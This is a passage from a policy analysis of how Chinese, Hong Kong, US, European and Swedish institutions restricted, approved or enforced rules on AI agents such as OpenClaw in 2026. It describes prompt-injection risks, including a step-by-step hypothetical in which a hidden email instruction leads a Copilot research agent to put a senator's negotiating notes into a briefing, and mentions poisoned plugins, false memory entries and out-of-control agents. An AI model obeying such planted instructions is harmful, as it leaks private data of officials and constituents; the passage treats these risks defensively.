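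CNCERT's list of dangers included stolen credentials, accidental deletion and poisoned plugins, according to TechNode (2026). The Hacker News (2026) adds prompt injection through web pages. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports the alert's warning that an attacker who found a way in could easily take over the whole machine.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database, known as NVDB, published the most detailed advice the next day. It drew up the advice with agent providers and security companies and called it "six dos and six don'ts", as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reported. The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), tells users to:

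- run the latest official version, and no third-party mirrors or old releases;
- keep the agent off the public internet;
- grant only the permissions a task needs, never an administrator account, and confirm any step that deletes files, sends data or changes settings;
- read a skill's code before installing it, and refuse skills that ask for a password or want to run a script;
- avoid unfamiliar websites and untrusted documents;
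- install patches promptly and leave logging switched on.

Some of this is hard to comply with, because an official who wants an agent to answer meeting requests has to let it read emails from strangers, which are untrusted documents.

NVDB also covered four settings in which people use OpenClaw. For offices, it advised putting the agent on a separate part of the network, testing it before deployment, keeping complete logs and barring unapproved copies from the internal network. The last measure amounts to a prior-approval rule like the one in the milder notices, while the outright bans went further than the ministry's public advice.

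The advice on financial trading may help explain why banks were among the first to receive notices. NVDB warned that false entries in an agent's memory could lead to wrong trades, and that an out-of-control agent might place repeated orders. It recommended human review and an emergency mechanism to stop trading.

NVDB's closing advice lists party and government bodies among the users who can protect themselves with security tools and ordinary antivirus software, so NVDB did not assume that officials would stop using OpenClaw. The advice appeared on the same day as Bloomberg's report. State bodies may have failed to coordinate, but the notices more likely left room for approved use, since some of them called only for approval.

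The central bank was vaguer. At its annual technology conference on 11 March, it called for a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" approach to AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware. The statement covered all AI in the sector and included no specific instructions on OpenClaw. On 10 March, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had announced that it would begin trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March, which suggests that the government does not intend to keep agents out permanently.

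More advice followed on 22 March, when CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). The guidelines recommended that ordinary users run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer within the real one (Newsgd, *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, 2026). This limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it also means buying a second computer or learning to set up a virtual one.

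Huanqiu reproduced a separate, stricter warning for industrial companies. The warning advised them in principle not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions, because an agent that ignored an operator's commands could halt a production line or damage equipment.

Some institutions published their own notices. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on using OpenClaw safely, repeats many of the official warnings and cites more than 340,000 installations exposed to the internet worldwide. It also warns about strangers who charge to install OpenClaw on other people's computers, since the installer may be an attacker.

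### Subsidies, and a "Government Lobster"

Several local governments in China wanted to support OpenClaw, which Chinese users call the lobster, after its logo. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, released draft support measures on 7 March, and the high-tech zone in Wuxi did so on 9 March, according to Caixin (2026).

Longgang proposed up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for companies that contribute important code, and up to 10 million in equity investment for promising young firms. In *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'*, the Longgang government also promises solo startups three months of free computing power, and developers free installation and access to anonymized public data. Wuxi's maximum was 5 million yuan. The Wuxi government (2026) also offered up to three years of rent-free office space to "one-person companies", whose founders rely on AI instead of employees.

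Cheng (2026) found in *China's OpenClaw push* that four more districts joined within the week and that the largest package came to 20 million yuan per recipient. The packages were nearly identical, which suggests the districts copied one another in a hurry. They were drafts, and the sums were maximums, so the headlines about millions in subsidies describe offers rather than payments.

Local and central officials have different incentives. A district that attracts a successful software company gains jobs and tax revenue, while the damage from a leaked ministry file falls mostly on someone else. Cheng calls the pattern "local sprint, central boundary". Since the subsidies were for companies and the notices applied to public employees, a district could follow both policies.

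This explanation fits Futian, another Shenzhen district, less well because its government used the technology itself. On the weekend before the notices became known, it launched "digital employees" built on DinTal Claw, a localized version of OpenClaw. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that when someone applies to change a health permit, the system downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives officials an opinion within minutes, while the manual check could take a full working day. The system also sorts public complaints and looks for their causes, which used to take staff up to a month.

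These figures come from the district and its contractor, so they may be overly favorable. The contractor's chief scientist, Xiao Yanghua, said government departments across the country were asking for similar systems.

The notices appear to have concerned copies of OpenClaw that staff installed themselves, rather than official systems such as Futian's "Government Lobster". The district commissioned that system and a contractor built it. It runs on the government's external network under existing cloud security. A clerk who installs a private copy makes all the decisions about permissions, skills and models alone.

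### The 2025 guidelines on AI in government

Chinese offices already had guidance that made a private installation hard to justify. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued in October with the state planning commission, list 13 uses for AI in government, from drafting documents to predicting disasters. They also set out how to deploy it:

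- For general tasks such as drafting, offices should use only market-tested models that the supplier has filed with the cyberspace regulator.
- Provinces and central bodies may install models centrally and share them. County-level governments should in principle use the models of the government above them and not build their own.
- Staff must keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models.
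- AI has a "supportive" role, and departments have to log its use and intercept attacks such as prompt injection.

A clerk's own copy of OpenClaw could easily violate all four. It might send work secrets to an unfiled foreign model, and the department would have no log. Futian's system fits the guidelines better. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, ranks as a county-level government, but an agent is not itself a model, so the district could comply by running its agent on models the city provides.

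The guidelines, issued five months before the notices, also encourage departments to explore AI agents. They are presented as a "basic reference" for government departments, so they are less binding than the many uses of "shall" in the English text suggest. But they repeat secrecy requirements from separate rules that officials must obey. The March notices may therefore have added little beyond naming OpenClaw, at least for anyone handling sensitive files.

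### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions, a policy document on AI agents. It defines an agent by its autonomy, a definition that covers both OpenClaw and its Chinese adaptations.

The Opinions' most useful idea for a workplace is to divide decisions into three tiers. Geopolitechs' translation, *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), lists them: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorization, and those an agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent has decided and has the final say over it.

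In the case of the official with the meeting requests, only the official might be able to grant access to the mailbox, while the agent might need authorization to send a reply but be able to find a free hour on its own. This is a guess, because the Opinions call for someone to draw the boundaries but don't assign sending an email, or any other specific action, to a tier.

The Opinions also divide uses by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where agents may operate, and can require filing, testing and recalls. Lower-risk fields, such as "office work", are left to self-assessment and industry self-regulation, although two months earlier state employers had treated office computers as the danger. The Opinions don't specify which category a ministry's office would fall into.

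They strongly encourage government use of agents. They propose agents that help officials process applications, as Futian's already do, and agents that advise the public on policy at any hour or tell people about services before they ask. Other items cover courts, policing and city planning. They don't address what officials may install on work computers, so they neither repeal nor confirm the March notices.

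Accounts differ on how binding the document is. Xinhua calls it "implementation guidelines", while Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) refers to both guidelines and rules. English translations also differ. Geopolitechs' version says efforts "shall adhere" to safety and controllability, which reads like a legal duty, while the bilingual version from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, has "we will adhere". The Chinese phrase, 坚持安全可控, has no subject and no word for "shall". It is literally closer to "persist in safety and controllability", the usual language of a policy program.

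The rest of the document's provisions also mostly encourage, support or explore something. It sets no penalties and no compliance deadline for companies. It mentions filing, testing and recalls, but regulators are to impose these under other existing laws and standards. The closing part directs the three issuing bodies to refine supporting policies and monitor progress. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes the next steps in the same terms.

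The Opinions commit the three bodies to a program but do not directly bind companies or individuals. Lower officials will treat them as a statement of what Beijing wants. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer whom Caixin consulted, saw them as a policy basis for pilots by the government, state-owned firms and technology platforms. An agency that wanted to try AI agents could cite the Opinions, but it would still need permission under its own security rules.

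The Chinese government wants agents to be widely used. The Cyberspace Administration linked the Opinions to the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims for an adoption rate above 70 percent for agents and new smart devices by 2027. A target that broad can hardly exclude public employees, so the March notices look more like an attempt to control which agents enter government offices than a rejection of agents.

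### Security caution or preference for domestic products

Officials may have issued the notices because they feared what OpenClaw could do on a work computer, or because they wanted Chinese software there instead of a foreign program whose creator had joined OpenAI in February.

The second explanation has precedents. China dropped foreign antivirus suppliers in 2014, and in 2023 managers reportedly told staff to keep foreign phones out of central government offices. Bloomberg also pointed to Xi Jinping's view of data as central to national security, and to a fear in Beijing of losing control over a potentially important technology. But its example of that fear was the campaign against Alibaba and other Chinese internet companies, and officials with the same fear would worry about a domestic agent too.

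The Opinions give this reading some support. They include a request that Chinese open-source communities make agents work with open-source chips, operating systems and models, which Geopolitechs interprets as a wish to avoid depending entirely on foreign technology. In late April Beijing had also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based agent startup. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* treats the decision as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. But Beijing could want to own the agent industry and still have a different reason for keeping OpenClaw off banks' computers.

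The evidence from March mostly suggests that the motive was security rather than promoting domestic products. NVDB's advice does not mention that OpenClaw is foreign. NVDB told users to download the official version, which comes from the foreign project, and to avoid third-party mirrors. A ministry trying to move people to domestic products would be unlikely to give that advice. Longgang was also offering money to companies that contributed code to international AI communities. Bloomberg reported that official warnings focused on the technology. On 9 March, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, ran a long interview with an expert from an institution linked to the technology ministry, who discussed the dangers of agents in industries from finance to energy.

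No published text shows whether the notices also covered Chinese versions of OpenClaw, which would be the best test of whether security or a preference for domestic products was behind them. Security would be a poor explanation if a bank barred OpenClaw but allowed Tencent's adaptation with the same permissions and skills, and a preference for domestic products would be a poor one if it barred both. Investors seem to have feared the broader ban, since shares in MiniMax, which sells an adaptation, fell on the news, but they had not seen the notices.

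At least one government office, in Futian, could run a Chinese adaptation of OpenClaw. This doesn't settle whether the restrictions came from security caution or a policy of buying Chinese, because Futian's system differed both in origin and in how carefully the district had set it up. Security caution still explains more of the public evidence, including the prior-approval notices. Those notices would allow OpenClaw once someone had checked it, which would serve little purpose under a policy of buying Chinese.

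### Hong Kong's change of policy

Hong Kong at first left the decision on OpenClaw to each department, then issued a general instruction four days later. On 12 March, the day after Bloomberg's report, the Digital Policy Office, which oversees government IT, warned about OpenClaw's permissions, data leaks and system security. The Standard reported that the office advised isolating the program, protecting stored keys and checking where plugins came from. Departments had to carry out a risk assessment before installing any software, including OpenClaw.

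The office had not told departments to stop using OpenClaw, according to GMT8 Press' *Hong Kong Digital Office*. Departments could use the program if they had considered whether they needed it, what it did, its track record and its risks. The office did not know how many departments were using it.

On 16 March Sun Dong announced that departments were not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to the government network. In RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026), he cited the uncertainties around the program and its security risks but mentioned no breach in a Hong Kong department. His officials had described the same dangers four days earlier. The mainland's move may have influenced him. A general rule was also practical, because otherwise every department would have had to examine the same fast-changing program separately.

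AFP quoted Sun as saying that the instruction applied "at the present stage". It left out computers that are not connected to the government network, so a department could still try OpenClaw on an isolated machine, which is roughly how the Digital Policy Office had advised everyone to run it.

Paul Chan, the financial secretary, was more positive. He compared OpenClaw to an "electronic employee" and said its risks should not lead to an outright ban, according to The Standard's *Financial chief calls for improvements to OpenClaw amid cybersecurity concerns*. His remarks were about the technology in general and do not contradict Sun's, which were about the government's own computers.

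Sun gave a more careful account on 22 April in *LCQ19*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator. It states that departments "were advised" not to install agents on computers connected to the internal network, but "must" conduct risk assessments before installing any software. Newspapers had reported that the government barred or prohibited OpenClaw. The measure was formally advice, though it may have had much the same effect as a ban, because a department head who installed OpenClaw anyway would have to go against the office in charge of government IT and explain that decision in a risk assessment.

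The reply also widened the scope. Sun had named OpenClaw in March, but in April he wrote of "related AI agents" without defining the phrase. It could mean only adaptations such as MaxClaw, or any agent with similar access. In the second case, Hong Kong would be moving from restricting a specific program to restricting agents by function.

Some uses of OpenClaw were probably off limits to Hong Kong officials before the notices. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ8* explains that the Digital Policy Office issued a guide in February 2026 that forbids officials to enter confidential or personal data into external or public AI platforms. An official who used OpenClaw with an outside company's model to read a department's mailbox would very likely break that rule.

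By July, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office was also offering government departments more than 260 alternative AI tools that had passed a technical screening. The tools were for work such as translation, summaries, data analysis and drafting official documents.

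## Rules based on function and lists of approved tools

Hong Kong's technology secretary widened his advice on OpenClaw to "related AI agents", leaving department heads to work out which programs he meant. The US Senate, the European Parliament and Sweden's Government Offices have each tried to cover a whole class of AI tools at once. The Senate has a short list of approved tools and reportedly bars software that can search its files unaided. The Parliament switched off a group of functions on its phones and tablets. Sweden's ministries kept one assistant they had reviewed, and blocked two rivals.

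### The Senate's three chat tools

Senate staff have had some access to chatbots since 2023. At first they could use ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In October 2025 the Senate adopted a framework with two tiers, one for non-sensitive data and one for official Senate data. A tool can therefore be approved for rewording a press release but not for working on a draft bill.

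No tool reached the upper tier until March 2026. That month, the chief information officer of the sergeant at arms, whose office runs the Senate's computers and security, approved Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise in a one-page memo. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the text. All employees could use Copilot Chat immediately, and each would also get a free license for one of the other two.

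The memo tells staff that Copilot Chat receives no Senate data unless a user puts it in a prompt, and that Copilot does not search drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats "on its own". In September, NPR reported that the Senate was keeping agents from its staff. Chen's account of that report uses almost the same words as the memo, but presents them as a general ban on any platform with such access. Tools of this kind, including Claude Code, are "either still under evaluation or not authorised".

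These accounts don't quite match. The memo's sentence describes one Microsoft product, Copilot Chat, and the memo contains no rule about what other products may access. The prohibition may be in the Senate's AI policy, which the memo refers to but the Senate doesn't publish. Or someone may have read the description of Copilot Chat as a rule.

Whether there is a general prohibition makes little difference to an aide who wants Claude Code today, because it isn't on the list, but it matters a lot for which tools can be added later. A general prohibition would prevent the sergeant at arms from approving any agent that searches the mailbox, however safe. Without one, she could approve such an agent next week, and the remark that some are under evaluation suggests this is possible.

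Outsiders can't settle the question. Aubrey Wilson of the PopVox Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology, told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes its list of approved tools or the requirements for getting onto it.

### The House list and the complaint about lawmakers

The House of Representatives has approved the same three chatbots and Claude Pro, a paid Anthropic subscription. WDBO's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* notes that the Senate memo omitted Claude during Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration. The dispute may have made Senate administrators cautious, but the president's directive didn't bind them, since it was addressed to federal agencies and not to Congress.

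Subscriptions are awkward to put on an approved list because the vendor decides what they include. Anthropic's Pro plan includes Claude Code, the agent that Senate staff can't have. The House may have told its staff not to use Claude Code, but its rules aren't public either.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR that lawmakers often write rules for technology they have never used. On the day of NPR's report, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department could set safety rules. Legislators voting on such a bill would probably learn things from using an agent for an afternoon that they wouldn't learn from a briefing, such as how much it can do unsupervised and how odd its mistakes can be.

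The security reply is that a Senate office is a bad place to learn this. Anyone can write to a senator, so an attacker can easily put hidden instructions in front of an agent that reads the mail. The same mailbox holds private details from people asking for help with a visa or a pension. The office therefore has two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, private data and untrusted content, before anyone installs an agent.

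But senators don't need to connect an agent to Senate mail to find out what agents do. They could use one at home with a private account, or the sergeant at arms could provide a few isolated laptops with fake mailboxes. Kovacevich's complaint is a good argument for providing the laptops but a much weaker one for changing the rule on Senate data.

### Built-in features at the European Parliament

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the tablets and smartphones it issues to members and staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web page summaries. Email, calendars and other everyday apps kept working. The Parliament would not name the manufacturers or operating systems because it considered the information sensitive.

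The Parliament's IT department concluded that it could not guarantee the safety of features that send data to the cloud for processing. A member who taps "summarize" above a long email can't easily see whether the phone writes the summary or sends the email to a company's server. Officials who use a chatbot choose to paste in the text, whereas a built-in feature can send it in the course of reading email, and may have been added by an update that nobody at the Parliament asked for.

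The Parliament's restriction is based on function: it targets features that send content off the device, most of which are not agents. It covers a summary of a public news page if the phone uses a cloud service to produce it, even though the page contains nothing secret. An agent running entirely on the device would not raise the Parliament's stated concern, even if it could delete a member's whole mailbox.

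The measure also applied only to features built into the devices. It did not stop a member from pasting the same email into a chatbot in a browser, though other rules may have.

The Parliament could only advise members about their personal phones and tablets. It told them to check the AI settings, not to expose work email or internal documents to tools that "scan or analyze content", and to be cautious with outside AI apps that ask for broad access to data. The last warning applies well to agents, which are of little use without such access.

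The Next Web connects the decision with a wider European push for digital sovereignty, in which some members want to replace Microsoft's products with European ones. But the stated reason doesn't depend on nationality, since a European company's server would raise the same problem if the IT department couldn't check what happened there. The Parliament has said nothing about the manufacturers, so it is hard to tell whether their nationality also played a part.

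### Sweden's block on ChatGPT and Claude

The Swedish block became public when Swedish Radio's news program Ekot obtained leaked internal information about it, as Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026) reported on 23 October, three days before the block took effect. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) describes it as a ban on the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who tries to open either one on a work computer is redirected to Microsoft's Copilot, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The redirect gives staff an immediate alternative, so they have less reason to use a private phone.

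PCWPlus' *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból* explains why the Government Offices were worried about having no agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a suitable contract, what an official types may end up on outside servers that the state has little control over, possibly outside the European Union, and the company may use it to train its models.

Officials had some evidence that staff were careless. Dolejš reports in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* that an internal review at Trafikverket, the transport agency, found employees putting sensitive information into ten different AI tools. This is a stronger reason for concern than the mere possibility of a leak, although it comes from a different agency and doesn't show that anyone misused the data. The tax agency and the National Board of Institutional Care have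 blocked the same two products, and the enforcement authority, which collects debts, is considering doing so.

The Government Offices allowed Copilot because they had assessed its risks and added safeguards. They have kept the details secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the assessment was. The press accounts also don't mention any review that ChatGPT and Claude failed. Copilot may have been the only product they examined, which is plausible for an office that already has Microsoft software.

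The models behind the blocked products were evidently acceptable, since some staff can still reach them through Intric. Intric is an outside company's platform, although Dolejš describes it as the Government Offices' own creation. Intric (2026) announced in July that it had won the contract to supply the platform, on Swedish infrastructure and without dependence on foreign cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic don't let customers download the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so requests for those models presumably still travel to servers outside Intric's platform. The Government Offices would therefore have a contract and some control over what data leaves the platform, but no guarantee that all of it stays there.

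It is unknown whether the review of Copilot covered agent functions. Microsoft uses the name both for a chat tool that can access only what the user gives it and for products that search a customer's mail and files. If the reviewers looked only at the chat tool, their approval doesn't apply to agents. If they looked at a version connected to the mailbox, they accepted a tool that can access much more than a chatbot in a browser window.

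A contract would be poor protection in that case, because even if it stopped Microsoft from training on a minister's email, a stranger could still send the minister an email with hidden instructions. Researchers have already found that weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, among other products. The extra safeguards may address it, or they may concern only storage and logins.

The Government Offices don't seem to oppose agents as such, since their contract with Intric lets employees build and run AI assistants on the Offices' own data. The rule moves staff from services they chose themselves to services their employer has arranged, so headlines about Sweden banning AI are misleading.

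### Permission with conditions

Other governments have put more effort into explaining how to use agents safely. Agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia issued guidance in 2026 on adopting agents, and Australia has guidance for officials who use public AI tools. This approach relies on limited permissions, a log of what the agent does, and human approval of risky steps. Singapore's November 2026 advice to consumers has details that would be useful to an employer too, but it doesn't show what Singapore lets its own officials install.

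Lee reports that the advice on permissions is to connect only the apps a task needs and to start with something less sensitive, such as a secondary email account. It also recommends keeping agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts. An agent connected to an inbox can read any one-time passwords that arrive there.

An agent with permission to read an official's email may also be able to get into other systems that nobody meant to give it access to, because many services let users reset forgotten passwords by email. An employer could reduce this risk by sending codes and reset links through a channel the agent can't read.

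The Singaporean agencies advise approving risky steps one at a time rather than choosing an "always allow" setting. That is safer as long as people read what they approve, but the official with the meeting requests could have to confirm dozens of actions a week. An employer might do better to let the agent accept meetings with colleagues by itself and ask for approval only when a message goes outside the government or carries an attachment.

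Logs matter because agents can behave differently even on similar tasks, so a week of good behavior doesn't prove much about the next. Lee also relays advice that, when something goes wrong, users should disconnect the affected accounts and save the activity records before they delete any suspicious memories or add-ons, since deleting first could destroy the evidence. They should also look for changes they didn't make, such as new email forwarding rules that keep sending copies of their mail to an attacker after the agent is gone.

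According to the advice, users are responsible for what their agents do and may also be legally liable. This makes sense for a consumer who chose the agent and its settings, but less sense in a government office, where the IT department may have chosen both. A clerk could fairly object to being blamed for a permission she could not change.

Allowing agents under conditions is more work for an employer than banning them. Someone has to set each agent's permissions, store the logs and read them. A ministry with a good IT department can do this and benefit from the agents. A small agency with two technicians may be right to refuse agents until a larger body has worked out settings it can copy.

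### What counts as an agent

A function-based rule needs a definition that an IT department can apply, but the obvious ones cover too much or too little. For example, the prohibition attributed to the Senate applies to platforms that can independently access drives, email or chats. Read literally, it covers antivirus software, backup programs and the search box on an ordinary computer. Out-of-office replies also respond to incoming mail without the user's approval each time. To exclude such tools, the definition has to mention an AI model that interprets what it reads.

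The word "independently" is harder to define. It could mean that the software acts without any instruction from the user, but that would allow the agent that answers meeting requests, because the official told it to answer them. It could also mean that the software chooses which emails or files to open. The second reading is much better, because the danger comes from material the user didn't choose and hasn't looked at.

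The word "can" is also a problem. Customers can connect ChatGPT and Gemini to their mail and files, so a rule based on everything a product can do might exclude all three tools the Senate has approved. A rule based on what a product can do as the employer has configured it would avoid this. It would also allow Claude Code on an isolated machine with no Senate data, which seems reasonable.

China's Implementation Opinions define agents by their autonomy, which an IT department can't easily measure. A workplace rule could instead ask what a particular setup opens and what it can change:

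| Software | AI model interprets the text | Chooses what to open | Sends, changes or deletes without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given a pasted email | Yes | No | No |
| Built-in summary of an open email | Yes | No | No |
| Research assistant that searches mail and files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent that answers meeting requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the settings require approval |
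| AI spam filter | Yes | No, it reads everything | Yes, it moves messages to the junk folder |
| Out-of-office reply | No | No | Yes |

An AI research assistant is the difficult case because it plans its own search and chooses what to read, but only produces a report for the user. A rule aimed at software that takes actions would permit it, while the Senate's reported rule would not. The stricter rule is easier to defend in an office that receives mail from strangers, because an assistant that has read a hostile email may put false or secret material into its report. The milder rule would probably be enough for an archive that contains only the government's own documents.

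The spam filter can also act by itself, but it has only one job, while an agent chooses among many possible steps and an attacker can try to influence that choice. A usable definition of an agent might therefore be software in which an AI model decides which internal material to open or which action to take next. Two technicians who looked at the same setup would usually agree on whether it met this definition, though some products would still be hard to classify.

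### An approved chatbot after an update

An approved list avoids most of this trouble because staff only have to look up a name, but the product behind that name can change. In April 2026, the month after the Senate memo, Microsoft added Copilot functions to its government clouds, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft expands Copilot agentic tools in government clouds* (2026). They included Researcher and Analyst, two agents that gather and synthesize large amounts of information, and Agent Builder, which lets customers make their own agents.

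It is not publicly known whether the Senate turned any of these on. Suppose it did, and an administrator let Researcher read an office's mail and shared folders.

1. In March an aide pastes a constituent's letter about a water bill into Copilot Chat and asks for a summary. Copilot sees the letter and nothing else.
2. In April Researcher appears next to the chat window. The aide asks it for a briefing on everything the office has received about the bill, and it searches the mail and the folders for relevant material.
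3. One email contains a hidden instruction to quote the senator's negotiating notes as background. If the model obeys, the notes go into the briefing.
4. The aide skims the briefing, finds it useful and forwards it to an interest group that asked for the office's view.

Researcher never sent anything itself, and a person approved the final step. The notes still got out because the aide had no reason to suspect they were there.

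A list that names "Copilot" would have allowed all of this, although nobody had approved the new function. The Senate's memo names Copilot Chat, so a careful reader could conclude that Researcher needs its own approval, but an aide who sees both under the same brand might miss the distinction. A function-based rule would exclude Researcher as soon as it could search the mail, but only if somebody noticed the update and applied the rule to it. A list also requires someone to keep up with what Microsoft releases.

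The most reliable protection is to keep new functions off until the employer has reviewed them. Administrators can do this for many products on managed devices, and the European Parliament did something similar when it disabled the features already on its phones. Staff then wait longer for useful functions, and some of that waiting will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Agent Builder is harder to approve through a list. An administrator who approves it also approves, in effect, every agent staff make with it, and those agents may have very different permissions. The approval would have to limit which data Agent Builder can access, or require a check on each new agent before anyone uses it. Sweden's Government Offices face the same decision about the assistants their staff build with Intric.

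A vendor can replace the AI model behind a chatbot or agent without changing the tool's name or interface. Niu and colleagues found that the same program could be far easier to attack with one model than with another. An approval may therefore rest on tests of a model that the tool no longer uses.

The two designs work better together. An institution can use a function-based test to decide what goes on the list, and record in each entry the exact product, the enabled functions, the data it may handle and the next review date. Based on public information, the Senate comes closest to this, since its memo specifies the chat version of each Microsoft and Google tool and the framework ties approval to a tier of data. The House's entry for Claude Pro is less specific. If it covers the whole subscription, Anthropic can give House staff a new agent without anyone in the House deciding that they should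 have it.

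## How restrictions reach official and personal devices

Once an institution has decided which AI tools to allow, its IT department has to apply the decision to every computer and phone that handles its work. The department checks what staff have installed, blocks new installations and network connections, monitors for use that gets past the blocks, removes any banned tools it finds and records exceptions. Managers may then have to discipline staff who broke the rules.

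American auditors and security companies have checked how well agencies carried out bans on Kaspersky and TikTok. Those checks did not cover bans on AI agents, most of which are less than a year old. China has published no figures on compliance with its OpenClaw notices.

### Finding the software

A software inventory lists the programs on each machine. A small management program on the machine usually compiles the list and reports it to the IT department. The inventory will show an ordinary installation of OpenClaw on an office computer, but it misses computers that don't run the management program and rarely lists the components inside other products.

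The 2017 search for Kaspersky products ran into both problems. By mid-November, two months after the directive, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15 percent of those had found some. Jeanette Manfra of Homeland Security gave these figures at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2018). The other six agencies were very small, some with six to ten people, and had no tools for the search.

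Manfra believed that most of the copies had come bundled with other purchases, such as new computers. NASA had no record of paying for Kaspersky, but since 2013 it had found the software preinstalled on a small number of machines. An agency that searched only its purchase records would have missed these copies.

An inventory also does little good if nobody acts on it. Homeland Security's inspector general examined 650 apps on phones in the department's intelligence office and found that more than three-quarters posed security risks, were prohibited or allowed prohibited activities, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog flags lagging mobile device security, management*. Some had links to foreign adversaries. The department later ordered every civilian agency to remove DeepSeek.

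Inventories also go out of date. Biometric Update's *CBP fails to protect data on tens of thousands of mobile devices* reports that some phones US Customs and Border Protection had listed as retired were still enrolled in its management system more than a year later.

### Blocking installation

Bayton's *How do I manage generative AI apps and features on managed devices?*, a guide for administrators of Android phones, describes two ways to control apps through remote device management. With an allowlist, only approved apps appear in the phone's app store. With a blocklist, the system deletes existing copies of the apps the administrator names and blocks new installations. A blocklist works well against TikTok, but blocking OpenClaw requires an entry for every adaptation.

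Some people who appear to defy app restrictions are using devices that were never set to enforce them. The Pentagon's inspector general found dating apps, fantasy football and an app for dealing in luxury yachts on official phones. In many cases the users had not necessarily bypassed any controls, because the phones let them download the apps, according to DefenseScoop's *Military personnel used banned apps on DOD-issued mobile devices, IG finds* (2023).

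The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had turned on the setting that blocks TikTok but missed some phones. A 2023 report by its auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying With the No TikTok*, found 23 phones that could still download the app. Communications staff used them to monitor social media, and the IRS had left them unmanaged because they never connected to its network. The IRS first told the users not to search TikTok and had each of them confirm in writing that the app wasn't on their phone. In August 2023 it enrolled the phones in device management, so it no longer needed those confirmations.

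The same gap could easily arise with agents. Hong Kong and mainland China both advise people to run OpenClaw on an isolated machine, and IT departments may well leave such machines out of their management systems for the reason the IRS gave. Leaving them out is fairly safe while they hold no official data, but not once someone logs in to a work account on one.

### Blocking network access

A network filter blocks connections to listed addresses. It covers both browsers and apps on every device that uses the office network, including a visitor's phone. It doesn't affect a phone that uses mobile data.

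Filters also depend on someone applying the list to every device and browser. In May 2023 the Treasury told its agencies to block 26 sites and apps connected with TikTok's owner. When TIGTA tested IRS devices about two weeks later, the computers blocked 25 of them and the phones only five. The auditors couldn't find a website or current app for nine of the 26, so the phones did somewhat better than that figure suggests. The IRS began fixing both kinds of device as soon as the auditors told it. Browsers can create the same kind of gap because an administrator has to configure Chrome and Edge separately.

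The larger gap was in the IRS's criminal investigation division, which manages its own phones with a different vendor's software. More than 2,800 of its phones could open TikTok's website. About 900 of its employees could also reach the site from their computers through another company's software, which kept the computer from connecting to TikTok directly. Investigators may have good reasons to use such a tool, but a filter detects only traffic to the software company rather than to TikTok.

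An agent's traffic may not identify it either. If an office allows connections to OpenAI because it has approved ChatGPT, a filter may not be able to tell whether a connection comes from the chatbot or from an unapproved agent that uses an OpenAI model.

The filter can also differ from the written policy. The AI policy released with the New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *Official information request* (2025) states in its definition of the approved list that all AI systems are blocked by default, but elsewhere mentions only that the firewall blocks "some", such as DeepSeek, until they pass a risk assessment. If the second description is accurate, staff could open some unlisted tools and would have to remember not to use them.

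### Detecting use, and the ChatGPT uploads

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing files and messages for secrecy markings, keywords or patterns such as account numbers. If it finds a match, it raises an alert or stops the transfer. It can therefore catch misuse of a service that the filter allows.

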